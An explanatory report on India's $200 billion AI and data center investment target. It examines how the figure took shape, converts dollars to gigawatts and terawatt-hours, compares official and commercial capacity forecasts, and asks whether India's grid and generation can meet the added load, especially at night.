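# Power, land, water and grid capacity for India's $200 billion AI data center target

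## What is India's $200 billion target, and how is a data center's power measured?

A data center is a building or group of buildings containing computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere, along with the cooling and electrical equipment those computers need. India had about 1.57 gigawatts (GW) of data center capacity in August 2026, most of it around Mumbai and Chennai. In February 2026, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, said the country hoped to attract about $200 billion of investment in data centers and infrastructure for artificial intelligence (AI). Data centers draw electricity day and night, and many also need water for cooling. Whether India has enough power stations, transmission capacity, water and land for the buildout depends on how many data centers the money would pay for and how quickly they would be built, neither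 of which Vaishnaw has specified.

### How the figure took shape

In January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Vaishnaw forecast a smaller figure of up to $150 billion of AI infrastructure investment by the end of 2026. Companies had already committed $70 billion of this, according to Analytics India Magazine's *India to See Up To $150 Bn AI Infrastructure Investments in 2026*, and he thought another $50–80 billion was likely within twelve months.

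On 1 February the government presented its annual budget, which included a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud companies (firms that rent out computing over the internet), and the forecast rose the same day. Sharma (2026), in *Ashwini Vaishnaw expects AI and cloud investments to top $200 billion soon*, quoted the minister putting announcements at $90 billion and adding that he "wouldn't be surprised" to see more than $200 billion "in the coming months". In another conversation that day, Vaishnaw said the tax holiday itself would bring in "up to $200 billion", which made the figure a maximum instead of a minimum (Outlook Business, *Tax Holiday Could Drive $200 Billion in Data Centre Investments, Says Vaishnaw*, 2026). On 7 February, at a chip launch by the American company Qualcomm, he again gave it as a minimum, saying he expected investment to "exceed 200 billion dollars in the coming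 months" (ANI, *Data centres to be major pillar of India's growth journey*, 2026).

The target took its familiar form on 17 February at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, but news reports differ on what it covers and over what period. *India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment* (Roy, 2026), which draws on an email interview for the Associated Press, reported as much as $200 billion for data centers alone "over the next few years". ThePrint's *‘India to attract investments worth $200 billion in data centres’* (2026) also mentions only data centers in its headline and gives the period as two years, but it quotes Vaishnaw on investments that "would span all five layers of the AI stack". BestMediaInfo listed those layers as applications, models, compute, infrastructure and energy, with data centers belonging to the infrastructure layer. Business Standard's *India eyeing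 $200 bn AI investments across stack layers in 2 yrs* (2026) described the sum as investment commitments, or promises to spend, and Zee Business' *AI Mission 2.0 in pipeline* gave the period as two to three years.

The five-layer version is better supported. It matches the minister's quoted words, and *India’s AI Moment* (2026), from the government's press office, the Press Information Bureau (PIB), gives much the same account. It describes the $200 billion as flowing into the whole "AI ecosystem" over two years, alongside venture capital for start-ups. If this version is right, some of the money will go to software firms, chips and power plants, and the target will pay for fewer data centers than the headlines imply.

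The scope changed again within days. During the summit, Vaishnaw attributed close to $200 billion to the infrastructure layer alone, according to The Morung Express' *AI devices for educational institutions, $200 billion infra push* (2026). By 20 February he counted over $250 billion in infrastructure commitments and another $20 billion from venture capital firms. The larger sum covered data centers, computing capacity, digital connectivity and power systems, according to Deccan Chronicle's *$250 Billion Infra Commitments Secured at AI Summit* (2026).

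Piyush Goyal, the commerce minister, has since returned to the lower number. On 2 September he told company heads that the government expected about $200 billion of investment in the data center sector but gave no timeframe, according to IANS's *Govt expects $200 billion investment potential in India’s data centre industry* (2026). On 26 October, at a business forum in The Hague, he gave a timeframe of seven to eight years, according to press accounts compared in EconoTimes' *India’s Goyal Cites $200 Billion in Data Center Investment Potential* (2026). Spread over two years, $200 billion is $100 billion a year, compared with $25 billion a year over eight. That difference may matter more than the total to anyone planning power lines, which take years to build.

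### What the money consists of

All of these are expectations of future investment. In *India to See Over $200 Billion in AI Investments*, Kariappa (2026) describes the $200 billion as "not a single cheque being signed today". Two firmer sums lie behind it, about $70 billion under way and about $90 billion announced, but the minister and the press office have combined them in different ways.

Vaishnaw counts the $70 billion as part of the $90 billion. "If we add the other announcements, the total is about 90 billion dollars," he said on 7 February, according to ANI. exchange4media's *India must build AI infrastructure at home* (2026) and Mathew's *Investment in data centres may cross $200 bn* (2026) both report him saying on 1 February that $70 billion of the $90 billion in proposals had started moving into construction. The press office's 14 February explainer, PIB's *Budget 2026–27 Sets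 the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026), instead lists $70 billion under way and an "additional" $90 billion announced. An official factsheet in September also presented the $90 billion as additional, according to IANS's *India's data centre capacity likely to touch 8 GW by 2030* (2026).

The two figures add up to $160 billion, but that total probably counts the same $70 billion twice, since the minister's wording is more explicit and came first. By his account, $110 billion of the target had no announced project behind it in February, compared with $40 billion by the press office's account.

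"Under way" is also a loose term here, because Invest India, the government's investment promotion agency, describes $60–70 billion as investments *announced* for the next five years. The pledges Roy counted toward the $200 billion have similarly long schedules: $15 billion from Google over five years, $17.5 billion from Microsoft over four, and $35 billion from Amazon by 2030. Amazon's money is for expanding its business in India generally, so only part of it will go to data centers.

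The property consultancy CBRE puts investment commitments to Indian data centers since 2021 at about $173 billion, including $38 billion from the first half of 2026, according to IANS's *India's likely to add 200 MW data centre capacity in H2* (2026). This total is well above Vaishnaw's $90 billion, but it counts promised investment. A single announcement can involve a large sum. For example, PMIndia's *PM highlights remarkable momentum in India’s digital infrastructure journey* describes a plan by one developer, AirTrunk, to invest about $30 billion.

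### The tax holiday

The IT ministry says in NBM&CW's *India's Data Centre Capacity Grows Fourfold to 1,575 MW* that the central government gives no subsidy for setting up data centers, and that private companies build and own most of them. The government's main new incentive is the tax holiday. Without it, a foreign company that serves customers worldwide from computers in India could face Indian tax on part of that income. The budget proposal exempts this income for tax years 2026–27 through 2046–47, on conditions that PIB sets out. The government must list the foreign company by formal notification, and the IT ministry must do the same for the data center. The foreign company must buy its data center services from an Indian company and make any sales to Indian users through an Indian reseller.

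Both Indian companies still pay tax. If the data center company and the foreign company belong to the same group, they could agree on an artificially low price and leave little profit in India. The proposal addresses this with a "safe harbor", under which the tax authorities accept the Indian company's declared profit without detailed checks if it is 15% of its costs. A subsidiary that spends $100 million running a site would declare a profit of $15 million and pay tax on that.

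The exemption therefore favors sites that serve customers abroad, so the electricity demand it creates may not match India's own demand for computing. State governments also offer incentives. Systemiq's *Scaling India's Data Centre Ecosystem* (2026) counts fifteen states that have data center policies or use their IT and industrial policies for the same purpose.

### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and the size of a site

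The power industry measures data centers in megawatts (MW) rather than dollars. Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and 1,000 MW make 1 gigawatt (GW). Energy is the amount of electricity the site uses over time, so a site that draws 1 MW for one hour uses 1 megawatt-hour (MWh). National totals are given in terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to a million MWh. A site that draws 1 GW for a whole year uses 8.76 TWh.

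Suppose a data center's computers can draw up to 100 MW, which is called its IT load. Chillers, fans and transformers need electricity too, and engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. With a PUE of 1.4, the whole site draws about 140 MW when all the computers run at full power (somewhat more on a very hot afternoon, since PUE is normally a yearly average). The computers seldom all run at full power at once, so the site might average 112 MW over the year. Its load factor, or average power as a share of the maximum, would then be 80%, and over the year's 8,760 hours it would use about 981,000 MWh, or just under 1 TWh.

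If "100 MW" instead meant the whole site, the same assumptions would give only 0.70 TWh. Developers do not always specify which of the two they mean, and the gap grows with the size of the project.

Peak demand is the highest power that a country, state or city draws at one moment, and it determines how many power stations and power lines the system needs. If the peak falls at nine in the evening, when solar panels produce nothing, the data center in the example adds more than 100 MW to it, while a factory with a single day shift may add nothing.

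Ownership affects how fast a site's demand grows. In a colocation data center, an operator provides the building, power and cooling, and other companies install their computers inside. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, rent much of this space and also build their own sites. They accounted for more than 80% of the capacity customers took up in the first half of 2026, according to IANS. The property firm JLL expects them to build nearly 30% of new capacity themselves, according to IANS's *India's data centre capacity expected to jump to 6 GW by 2029* (2026). A colocation operator needs its grid connection before its halls fill up, so a site can have far more capacity than it uses. The amount of empty space is uncertain. JLL put vacancy at 2.8% in mid-2026, while another property firm, Cushman & Wakefield, put colocation vacancy at 14.9%, according to IANS's *India's data center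 capacity surges to 1,789 MW in Jan-June* (2026).

### How much capacity India has now

India's installed data center capacity rose from about 375 MW in 2020 to 1.57 GW in August 2026, according to the official factsheet reported by IANS. Capacity grew by roughly 200 MW a year over that period, and reaching the factsheet's projection of nearly 8 GW by 2030 would require adding well over 1 GW a year. The present total is less than 1% of India's installed generating capacity, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Government promotes sustainable growth of data centres through energy-efficient and clean energy* (2026). Most of the capacity is in and around Mumbai and Chennai. In 2025, when the ministry's total was just over 1,500 MW, Mumbai and neighboring Navi Mumbai had 790 MW and Chennai had 305 MW, according to CRN Asia's *India’s data centre capacity crosses 1.5 GW as metro hubs drive growth*.

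Commercial counts for mid-2026 are a little higher. JLL counted 1.6 GW in June, and Cushman & Wakefield counted 1.789 GW in the seven largest markets alone. CBRE expects 2 GW by the end of the year. The firms' figures for new supply in the first half of 2026 differ more proportionally, with 85 MW from JLL, 130 MW from CBRE and 178 MW from Cushman & Wakefield. The firms probably include different operators and use different criteria for when a new hall is finished.

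Some of the spread in capacity figures may come from what each one measures. The 1.7 GW in Energetica India's *India’s Data Centre Capacity Quadruples to 1.7 GW* (2026) covers only IT load. IANS calls the official 1.57 GW "power capacity" without specifying whether it covers only the computers or whole sites. At a PUE of 1.4, the sites' total power would be about 600 MW higher if the figure covers only the computers.

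Estimates differ most on how much capacity is under construction. Energetica India reports 1.3 GW, with another 3.2 GW of projects that have land, power and permits. Cushman & Wakefield counts 509 MW under construction and 3,351 MW in planning. By either estimate, less capacity is under construction than is already operating.

### From the power station to the computers

Electricity reaches a data center in stages. Transformers at the power station raise the voltage because high-voltage lines lose less energy as heat. The main long-distance lines run at 400 or 765 kilovolts. The interstate grid carries the power across state borders, and the state's own grid brings it to substations near the cities. From there a distribution company (discom) delivers it to customers. A small data center might connect at 33 kilovolts and a large campus at 220. On site, more transformers lower the voltage,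 and batteries and diesel generators supply power during outages.

India's constitution lets both Parliament and the state legislatures make law on electricity, so responsibility changes hands along the way.

| Stage | Who runs it | Who plans and regulates it |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Central government companies such as NTPC, state companies and private firms | The Central Electricity Authority (CEA) forecasts demand and plans the system. The central regulator, CERC, sets prices for centrally owned plants, and state regulators do so for state-owned ones. Auctions fix many other prices. |
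| Interstate grid | Power Grid Corporation and private firms own the lines. Grid Controller of India balances supply and demand. | The Central Transmission Utility (CTUIL) plans lines and handles applications to use them. The National Committee on Transmission (NCT) approves schemes or recommends them to the power ministry. CERC sets rules and charges. |
| State grid | The state transmission company and the state's control center | The state transmission company plans the lines, and the state regulator approves its charges. |
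| Distribution | The discom, usually state-owned, though private firms serve much of Mumbai and Delhi | The state regulator licenses the discom and sets its tariffs. |
| Data center | The site's operator | The CEA sets technical standards for connecting to the grid. |

The interstate grid exists to move power from regions with a surplus to regions with a deficit, the government told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of Parliament. To draw a set amount of power from this grid or inject it, a user needs a right called general network access (GNA). Most customers buy from their discom, which holds this access for them. A large customer can instead use open access, which means buying from another supplier, such as a solar farm two states away, and paying fees to have the power carried over the grid. No one can trace the farm's electricity to a particular building. Grid operators schedule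 how much the seller will put in and how much the buyer will take out in each 15-minute block, and the parties pay for any difference from the schedule. Some very large customers also bypass the discom's wires and connect directly to the interstate grid.

According to IANS, data center companies at Goyal's September meeting asked for transmission lines and substations to be planned for whole clusters of sites, and for it to be made easier to buy renewable power across state borders. They also asked for separate feeder lines, so that one fault does not cut off the supply, and for the full sanctioned load (the maximum a utility agrees to supply) from the first day.

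## How much electricity would the buildout need?

At recent Indian costs, $200 billion would pay for about 11 to 13 GW of data centers, including the computers. Government planners are preparing for more than that. Their projections of new load for FY32 have risen from under 6 GW in early 2025 to as much as 26.3 GW in July 2026, although the largest figures reflect developers' proposals, much of which may never be built. Commercial forecasts for 2030 range from about 3 GW to 12 GW.

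### From dollars to gigawatts

Converting the $200 billion into electricity demand depends mostly on whether that figure includes the computers. They cost more than the building, cooling and power equipment combined, and colocation tenants buy their own.

Crisil Ratings, an Indian credit rating agency, expects developers to invest more than 3 trillion rupees ($33 billion at 90 rupees to the dollar) over four financial years, according to Prokerala's *India's data centre capacity set for 5-fold surge by 2030* (2026). That investment would add roughly 6 GW, according to Makhana Mornings' *The power and customer risks behind India's data-centre forecast* (2026), so each megawatt would cost about $5.6 million. The cost per megawatt in rupees has hardly changed since Crisil Ratings' *Data centres to log Rs 45,000 crore investments in three fiscals* (2023). Crisil estimates that development costs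 in India are about a fifth lower than in several competing Asia-Pacific markets because land, construction and labor are cheaper.

ICRA, another rating agency, has a higher estimate of the cost per MW. It expects about $10 billion of investment between FY26 and FY28 to add 1.15–1.25 GW, or $8.0–8.7 million per MW, and its figures for developers' longer-term plans give nearly the same cost. The estimates may differ because of how the agencies count land, or money spent now on halls that open later.

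A third agency's forecast, CareEdge Ratings' *India's Data Centre Capacity to Grow 4x to ~4 GW by 2030* (2026), also estimates spending on computers. Lokmat Times' *Indian Data Centre capacity set to reach 4 GW by FY30* reports that developers would spend 1.5 trillion rupees over five years, and their tenants would spend nearly double that on IT equipment. India had 1.2 GW of colocation capacity in FY25, so reaching 4 GW would add 2.8 GW. Construction would therefore cost about $6 million per MW, or nearly $18 million per MW with the computers included.

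That second figure is an average across all kinds of tenants. Equipping a hall with AI chips costs considerably more than equipping it with ordinary servers, so the total for an AI site could be far higher. The $40 billion per GW in the last row below is only an illustration.

| Basis | What the money covers | Cost per GW | Capacity for $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisil Ratings | Building and power equipment | $5.6 billion | 36 GW |
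| CareEdge Ratings | Building and power equipment | $5.95 billion | 34 GW |
| ICRA | Building and power equipment | $8.0–8.7 billion | 23–25 GW |
| Google's Visakhapatnam project | A mixture | $15 billion | 13 GW |
| CareEdge Ratings | Building plus tenants' computers | $18 billion | 11 GW |
| Illustration | A site full of AI chips | $40 billion | 5 GW |

The $15 billion row is based on Google's pledge of that sum for a hub of about 1 GW at Visakhapatnam, a port city in Andhra Pradesh. It is only a rough guide because Google's total also covers undersea cables and other network links, and its Indian partners may be investing their own money. The headline figures also leave unclear how much is for chips rather than buildings, and whether the gigawatt is IT load. Still, the result is close to CareEdge's average with computers included, and 13 GW is a reasonable middle case.

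If the middle case's 13 GW covered only IT load, a PUE of 1.4 would bring the sites' total power to almost 19 GW. The middle case would fall to under 7 GW if half of the money went to the other layers of the AI stack that Vaishnaw listed.

### Why the official projections differ

The first official projection came in February 2025, when the power ministry told the Rajya Sabha that upcoming data centers would need 5,640 MW by FY32. The annex to that reply, *Regarding the Power Demand of Operational and Upcoming Data Centres in India* (2025), lists 22 entries by site, so readers can check the projection. Seventeen are in Chennai and total 2,970 MW. The largest single entry is 1,500 MW at Shadnagar in Telangana, while Visakhapatnam has only 200 MW.

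Even this projection, the lowest in the series, seems to assume too fast a buildout. The ministry expected 3,535 MW of the new demand by FY28, on top of the 854 MW (IT load) then in operation, for a total of about 4.4 GW, but ICRA expects a total of 2.4–2.5 GW by that year.

By December 2025, the projection for FY32 had more than doubled, to 13.56 GW. KNN India's *Data Centres Consume 1 GW Power, Demand Seen Rising Over 13 GW* (2025) reported that Shripad Naik, the junior power minister, gave the Rajya Sabha that figure. Millennium Post's *Power demand from data centres to reach 13.56 GW by 2031-32* reported that Jitin Prasada, Naik's counterpart at the IT ministry, repeated it in March 2026.

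That same month, a parliamentary committee published much lower figures from the IT ministry's secretary, its most senior civil servant. The secretary had testified that data centers were using about 1,020 MW, that this would double in two years, and that they might need "four to five gigawatts" in four to five years, according to ThePrint's *India data centres consume Himachal-sized chunk of power, set to match Jharkhand* (2026). The ministry had therefore given Parliament two estimates for the early 2030s that differed roughly threefold.

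The largest jump came on 27 July, when Naik told the Rajya Sabha to expect "an additional load of 26.3 GW" from AI data centers by FY32, as quoted in ANI's *AI Data Centre Boom to Drive 26.3 GW Power Demand, Renewables Lead* (2026). The earlier replies gave a total for all data centers, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But the rise seems to come mainly from a change of method. BTW Media reports that the new projection is based on projects that developers have proposed to state authorities, and Energetica India's *India's AI Data Centre Boom Set to Add 26.3 GW Load* (2026) gives a similar account.

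Andhra Pradesh helps explain how such a list could grow so quickly. The state's transmission company now expects data centers in and around Visakhapatnam to need nearly 15 GW over the next decade and counts 16 large projects at various stages, according to Power Peak Digest's *Andhra Pradesh plans transmission network for 15 GW data centre load*. Eighteen months earlier, the power ministry's list showed 200 MW there.

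A list of proposals will overstate what developers build, perhaps by a lot. Some projects will fail to find customers or money, and a developer comparing locations could propose the same project to two states. The government has not published a state-by-state breakdown or disclosed how many of the projects have secured grid connections, according to BTW Media. The longer-term estimates also seem to be based on proposals. T&D India gives internal estimates of about 26 GW by 2032 and 35.7 GW by 2040, so the load would rise by some 24 GW in the next six years and by under 10 GW in the eight after that. There is no obvious reason for demand for computing to slow like this, but the estimates would follow this pattern if planners know of many projects for the next few years and few beyond them.

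The official estimate of data center demand fell after July and then rose again. Indian Infrastructure's *Government promotes sustainable growth of data centres* (2026) reported in August that the CEA put demand at about 17 GW by FY32, and the September factsheet used the same figure. On 15 October, the CEA's chairperson, Ghanshyam Prasad, gave a figure of 24 to 26 GW that "might go slightly higher", according to Webindia123's *India's data-centre capacity may surge to 24-26 GW*.

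The 17 GW may be an older estimate that stayed in circulation, or it may be what the CEA expects developers to use out of the 26.3 GW of capacity they have asked for. The second explanation would fit Prasad's comparison of his 24 to 26 GW with a present level of just under 2 GW, which is close to India's installed capacity and about twice what the sites draw. It would also fit current usage, since 17 GW is 65% of 26.3 GW, and the 1,020 MW in use was about the same share of the 1.57 GW installed in August. However, no official has explained the figures this way, and Naik called the 26.3 GW a load in the reply.

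The cost is another reason to doubt the higher figure. At $15 billion per GW, 26.3 GW would cost almost $400 billion, twice the government's investment target, and developers would have to spend it by March 2032.

### What forecasters expect by 2030

Commercial forecasts look less far ahead and are mostly lower. The lowest is from Axis Capital, an Indian investment bank, which expects about 3 GW by 2030 and considers public targets of 6–8 GW inflated, according to ANI's *India Data Centre Capacity May Cap at 3 GW by 2030* (2026). The highest is from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which expects 12 GW, of which 6.5 GW would serve AI, according to Energetica India's *India Data Centre Capacity to Reach 12 GW by 2030* (2026).

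Several other projections fall in between. KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026) puts capacity at about 1.9 GW in FY26 and projects that developers will add about 4.5 GW over five years. The research firm Rubix Data Sciences projects 6.5 GW, according to Prokerala's *India's data centre capacity likely to quadruple to 6.5 GW by 2030* (2026). Deloitte's *Powering Asia Pacific's data centre boom* projects 8–10 GW.

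The last column of the table converts each forecast to energy, assuming that the capacity is the power of the whole site and that the load factor is 70%.

| Forecaster | Capacity | By | What it counts | Energy per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axis Capital | About 3 GW (range 2.8–3.6) | Mid-2030 | Operating capacity | 18 TWh |
| CareEdge Ratings | About 4 GW | March 2030 | Installed capacity, apparently colocation | 25 TWh |
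| KPMG | About 6.4 GW | FY31 | Installed capacity plus expected additions | 39 TWh |
| Rubix Data Sciences | 6.5 GW | 2030 | Installed capacity | 40 TWh |
| Crisil Ratings | About 7.5 GW | March 2030 | Colocation only | 46 TWh |
| Government factsheet | Nearly 8 GW | 2030 | Installed capacity | 49 TWh |
| Deloitte | 8–10 GW | 2030 | Data center capacity | 49–61 TWh |
| Wood Mackenzie | 12 GW | 2030 | Operating capacity, including 6.5 GW for AI | 74 TWh |

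The forecasts differ mainly in expected growth, and different ways of counting explain only a little of the spread. Axis starts from 1.4 GW today and Wood Mackenzie from 2.2 GW in 2025, a gap of 0.8 GW that widens to 9 GW by 2030. Axis expects capacity to roughly double, while Crisil, the government and Wood Mackenzie all expect it to grow about fivefold.

Crisil's and Wood Mackenzie's forecasts are closer than they look in the table, because Crisil leaves out the sites that cloud companies build for themselves. JLL estimates that these sites account for nearly 30% of new capacity, and including them at that share would raise Crisil's forecast to about 10 GW.

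Crisil's forecast also depends heavily on Visakhapatnam, Mumbai and Hyderabad, where it expects three-quarters of the new capacity to be built, according to Makhana Mornings. Nearly half of the upcoming capacity already has long-term customer contracts, Prokerala reports. These contracts lower the risk that data halls will stand empty, but they do not speed up power connections.

Deloitte expects AI-led demand to require an additional 40–45 TWh and data centers to reach 2.5–3% of national electricity consumption. Combined with its capacity forecast, this implies a load factor of 60–70%. S&P Global expects consumption to rise from 13 TWh in 2024 to 57 TWh in 2030, or 2.6% of India's generation. At a 70% load factor, that is a little over 9 GW. Worldwide, data centers used about 1.5% of electricity in 2024, and the International Energy Agency projects just under 3% in 2030, according to Outlook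 Business. If Deloitte and S&P Global are right, India's share would rise from well below the world average to about level with it.

### Can developers build that fast?

Axis bases its low forecast on shortages of equipment and people. The bank's report names only three brands of backup generator that meet the standards of the largest cloud companies: Caterpillar, Cummins and MTU. All three have orders for roughly the next two years. Skilled workers and contractors able to manage such projects are scarce. Approval for a power supply takes around 18 months. India's developers also tend to build upward because land is expensive, which makes construction slower than in countries where data centers have one or two floors.

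A project takes 28–36 months from the award of the contract to opening. Developers would therefore have to award contracts by November 2027 at the latest for their halls to count toward Crisil's forecast for March 2030.

Completions so far in 2026 fit Axis's forecast better than the others. Property firms' estimates of the capacity completed in the first half of the year range from 85 to 178 MW. Doubling those figures gives 170–356 MW for the year, compared with Rubix's counts of 387 MW of IT capacity for 2025 and 191 MW for 2024. CBRE expects another 200 MW in the second half, which would bring its 2026 total to about 330 MW. That is also below Rubix's 2025 figure, though comparisons between firms are rough.

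To reach 3 GW by mid-2030 from August's 1.57 GW, developers would have to add about 375 MW a year, almost exactly what they added in 2025. Crisil's forecast requires about 1.7 GW a year, more than four times that pace, and the government's forecast requires about 1.5 GW a year.

However, data halls that opened in early 2026 probably got their contracts in 2023 or 2024, before most of the large pledges. Those pledges would affect completions only from about 2028, so a slow pace of completions in 2026 doesn't rule out a surge at the end of the decade.

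Current construction is a better guide to the next two or three years. Operating capacity and capacity under construction total 3 GW by the higher of the two earlier counts, which matches Axis's forecast. Finishing every project that already has land, power and permits would bring the total to 6.2 GW, and reaching Crisil's 7.5 GW would require more than 1 GW of additional projects. Cushman & Wakefield's count is lower, which makes a quick rise seem even less likely.

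Crisil's past forecasts were more cautious. In 2023 it expected about 1,700 MW by March 2026, slightly more than the official count of 1,575 MW five months after that date. In November 2025 it expected 2.3–2.5 GW by March 2028, according to W.Media's *Indian DC operators' revenue to surge 20-22 percent annually till fiscal 2028* (2025). If that forecast proves right, developers would have to add 5 GW in the following two years to meet the new one.

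Some of the shortages could ease. Rules amended in 2022 require electricity customers with diesel generators to move to cleaner backup, including batteries, on timetables that state regulators set, according to replies published with *Rising Electricity Demand* (2026) from India's Ministry of Power. Batteries could replace some generators, but a large site would need a great many to get through a long outage. Campuses on open land outside the big cities may also avoid the delays of building upward. Power approvals are harder to speed up because they depend on whether the grid near a site has spare capacity.

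Axis does not expect developers to cancel the projects. It sees potential for 7–8 GW by 2035 if they complete everything they have announced. That is about the capacity Crisil expects in March 2030, so the two disagree mainly about timing. Axis is much further from the CEA. Its best case for 2035 is less than half the 17 GW that the CEA projects for FY32.

Current construction best supports an estimate of 3 to 4 GW by 2030. Fivefold growth is possible only if contractors, equipment makers and grid companies all work much faster from 2027 onward.

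### Energy over a year

Running constantly, 26.3 GW would use about 230 TWh a year. But the 1,020 MW that data centers were drawing was about 68% of the 1.5 GW installed in 2025, so a load factor of 70% is more realistic:

26.3 GW × 8.76 × 0.70 ≈ 161 TWh a year

The 161 TWh that data centers would add by FY32 is about 9% of the 1,707.5 TWh that India required in FY26, according to the Ministry of Power. It is also about six times what Jharkhand, a state of 38 million people, consumed in 2022–23. India's total requirement grew by an average of 41 TWh a year over the last two financial years. Data centers would add about 27 TWh a year, on top of new demand from air conditioners, factories and electric vehicles.

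At a load factor of 50%, roughly what Wood Mackenzie's figures for 2025 imply, 26.3 GW would use 115 TWh a year. At a 70% load factor, the total would be 226 TWh if the 26.3 GW were IT load and the PUE were 1.4. At the same load factor, the CEA's 17 GW would use 104 TWh, and the 13 GW that the investment target might buy would use about 80 TWh. If the CEA's 17 GW is already the average draw, it would use 149 TWh.

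India's peak demand reached a record 270.8 GW in May 2026, and the power ministry expects it to exceed 380 GW in FY32, according to S&P Global's *India power sector to face 26 GW load from AI data centers* (2026). At full power, data centers drawing 26.3 GW would account for about 7% of the FY32 peak and nearly a quarter of the growth leading up to it. Prasad says the CEA has already included data centers in its demand projections and is planning power stations accordingly, but this doesn't establish whether those stations can supply the load at every hour.

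Other officials seem to expect a much smaller buildout. On 14 October, the day before Prasad spoke, Abhay Karandikar, a member of the government think tank NITI Aayog, said that data centers might go from about 0.5% of India's electricity consumption to at most 2% over the next decade, according to Webindia123's *Data centres' share in India's electricity use may rise to 2%* (2026). The 0.5% figure is consistent with the 1,020 MW in use, but the 2% figure is hard to reconcile with the power ministry's projection. The government forecasts that India will need 3,365 TWh of electricity in FY36, according to Construction World's *AI and Data Centres Could Raise India's Peak Power Demand*, and 2% of that is 67 TWh, enough for about 11 GW of data centers at a 70% load factor. Wood Mackenzie expects data centers to use a far larger share, 7% of national demand by 2040, or about 200 TWh.

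## Can India generate enough power at every hour?

India already generates enough electricity at midday to supply many more data centers, but it has little to spare after sunset. On several hot nights in 2026, its power stations ran near their limits and still fell short of demand. Data centers draw nearly as much power at 3 a.m. as at noon, so coal plants, hydropower or storage will have to provide much of their supply. Most of the coal plants under construction are less than half finished, and operating batteries could meet the country's record demand for only about two minutes.

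### Capacity and demand in 2026

At the end of August 2026, India had 555 GW of generating capacity, about twice its record demand. The table compares this capacity, by source, with the CEA's plan for FY36. The current figures come from Sivalingam's *Quarterly energy snapshot for India* (2026) for the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, and the planned figures come from Power Line's *National Generation Adequacy Plan (2026-27 to 2035-36)* (2026).

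| Source | August 2026 | Planned for FY36 | Output after sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and lignite | 231 GW | 315 GW | Full, if the plant has fuel and no faults |
| Solar | 168 GW | 509 GW | None without storage |
| Wind | 59 GW | 155 GW | Varies with the weather |
| Large hydro | 52 GW | 78 GW | High while the reservoirs have water |
| Gas | 19 GW | 20 GW | Full, if fuel is available |
| Nuclear | 8.8 GW | 22 GW | Steady |
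| Biomass and small hydro | 16 GW | 22 GW | Partial |
| **Total** | **555 GW** | **1,121 GW** | |

On 21 May, when demand reached a record 270.8 GW, the daytime shortage was only 188 MW, according to Ease My Prep's *Power grid strains to meet peak daytime demand; government urges conservation* (2026), a summary of an Indian Express report.

Shortages were larger at night. On 22 May the shortage was 0.23 GW by day and 1.11 GW by night, Down To Earth (2026) reported. On 23 May there was no daytime shortage, but the night-time one grew to 1.43 GW, according to Down To Earth's next update. Night-time shortages had been larger in April, reaching 5.4 GW, according to SuperKalam's *Why India's widening night-time power gap concerns grid managers* (2026), another press digest. It also reports that faults had put 23.8 GW of coal and nuclear capacity out of service on 24 April. BigMint, a commodities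 data firm that analyzed the grid operator's daily reports, found that the worst day for unmet demand was 26 April, when India fell 45 gigawatt-hours (GWh) short, under 1% of the day's electricity.

The shortages were brief and small relative to the whole system, but they came when data centers were drawing only about 1 GW. Another 2 GW of constant load would have more than doubled the shortage on either of those May nights.

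Demand stayed high long after the summer. Das reported in *Unusual peak* that it reached 269 GW on 10 September because humid weather kept air conditioners running and weak rains left farmers pumping more water. The weak rains also reduced hydropower. On 25 September the power ministry ordered 112 coal plants that factories run for their own use to operate at full capacity from October through December.

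Fuel was also running low by then. Sivalingam found that power plants burned about 79 million tonnes of coal a month from June through September, while deliveries fell to 66 million tonnes in August. By the end of September, stocks were at 36% of the required level. The rating agency ICRA still lists low coal stocks as a risk, according to Business Standard's *India's power demand growth to average 8.5% in FY27, says ICRA report* (2026).

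### Do the official forecasts include the data centers?

The power ministry expects peak demand to rise from 289 GW in FY27 to 364 GW in FY31 and 388 GW in FY32 (Patel, 2026, *AI Data Centres May Add 26.3 GW to India's Power Demand*). If the FY32 figure doesn't already include the 26.3 GW of data center load, planners are preparing for a peak that is too low.

The demand forecasts probably include part of the data center load at most, because they are older than the estimate of that load. They come from the CEA's mid-term review of its national demand survey. CEA's *National Generation Adequacy Plan (2026-27 to 2035-36)* (2026), released on 19 March, already used the 289 GW figure for FY27, as Mercom India's *CEA Projects India's Peak Power Demand to Reach 459 GW by 2035-36* shows. The ministry did not publish the 26.3 GW data center estimate until July.

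The IT ministry told Parliament in March that government planning accounted for data centers' expected demand, according to PSU Watch's *Electricity demand from data centres to reach 13.56 GW by 2031-32*. The CEA may therefore have included the 13.56 GW projected at the time, but even this is doubtful. Power Line's *Strategic Framework* (2026), a longer account of the plan, mentions electric vehicles and green hydrogen as new sources of demand but not data centers. Outlook Business reported in the spring that the CEA was still preparing to tell states and discoms to include data centers in their own supply plans.

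If the forecast already includes 13.56 GW for data centers, the remaining 12.7 GW would raise the FY32 peak to about 401 GW. If it includes none, the peak would be about 414 GW.

Slower growth in other electricity demand could make room for the data centers. The CEA has an alternative scenario in which demand arrives a year later than in its main forecast, which would put the FY32 peak at 364 GW. Adding the data centers' full 26.3 GW gives 390 GW, almost exactly the main forecast. A one-year delay is plausible, because the highest demand so far in FY27 is 18 GW below the 289 GW that the CEA predicted. However, Business Standard reports that electricity use grew 11.7% between April and October, which suggests that demand isn't slowing.

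### A small share of demand and a large share of growth

Prasad, the CEA's chairperson, gave his estimate of 24 to 26 GW on 15 October and argued that "as a percentage of the overall demand it is not going to be much", according to Webindia123. He also said that the CEA had already planned for the load. The CEA reviews its plan every year, so he may have been referring to a newer forecast than March's.

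His arithmetic is right, since even the full 26.3 GW would be only about 7% of the FY32 peak. But power companies have to build enough capacity to meet the growth in peak demand. Data centers would account for 22% of the forecast 117 GW rise if the forecast includes them, or 18% of a larger rise if it doesn't.

The result is similar for energy. The CEA's FY36 forecast and its growth rate of 6.41% a year imply about 2,620 TWh in FY32, some 920 TWh more than in FY26. The data centers' 161 TWh would be about 18% of that increase.

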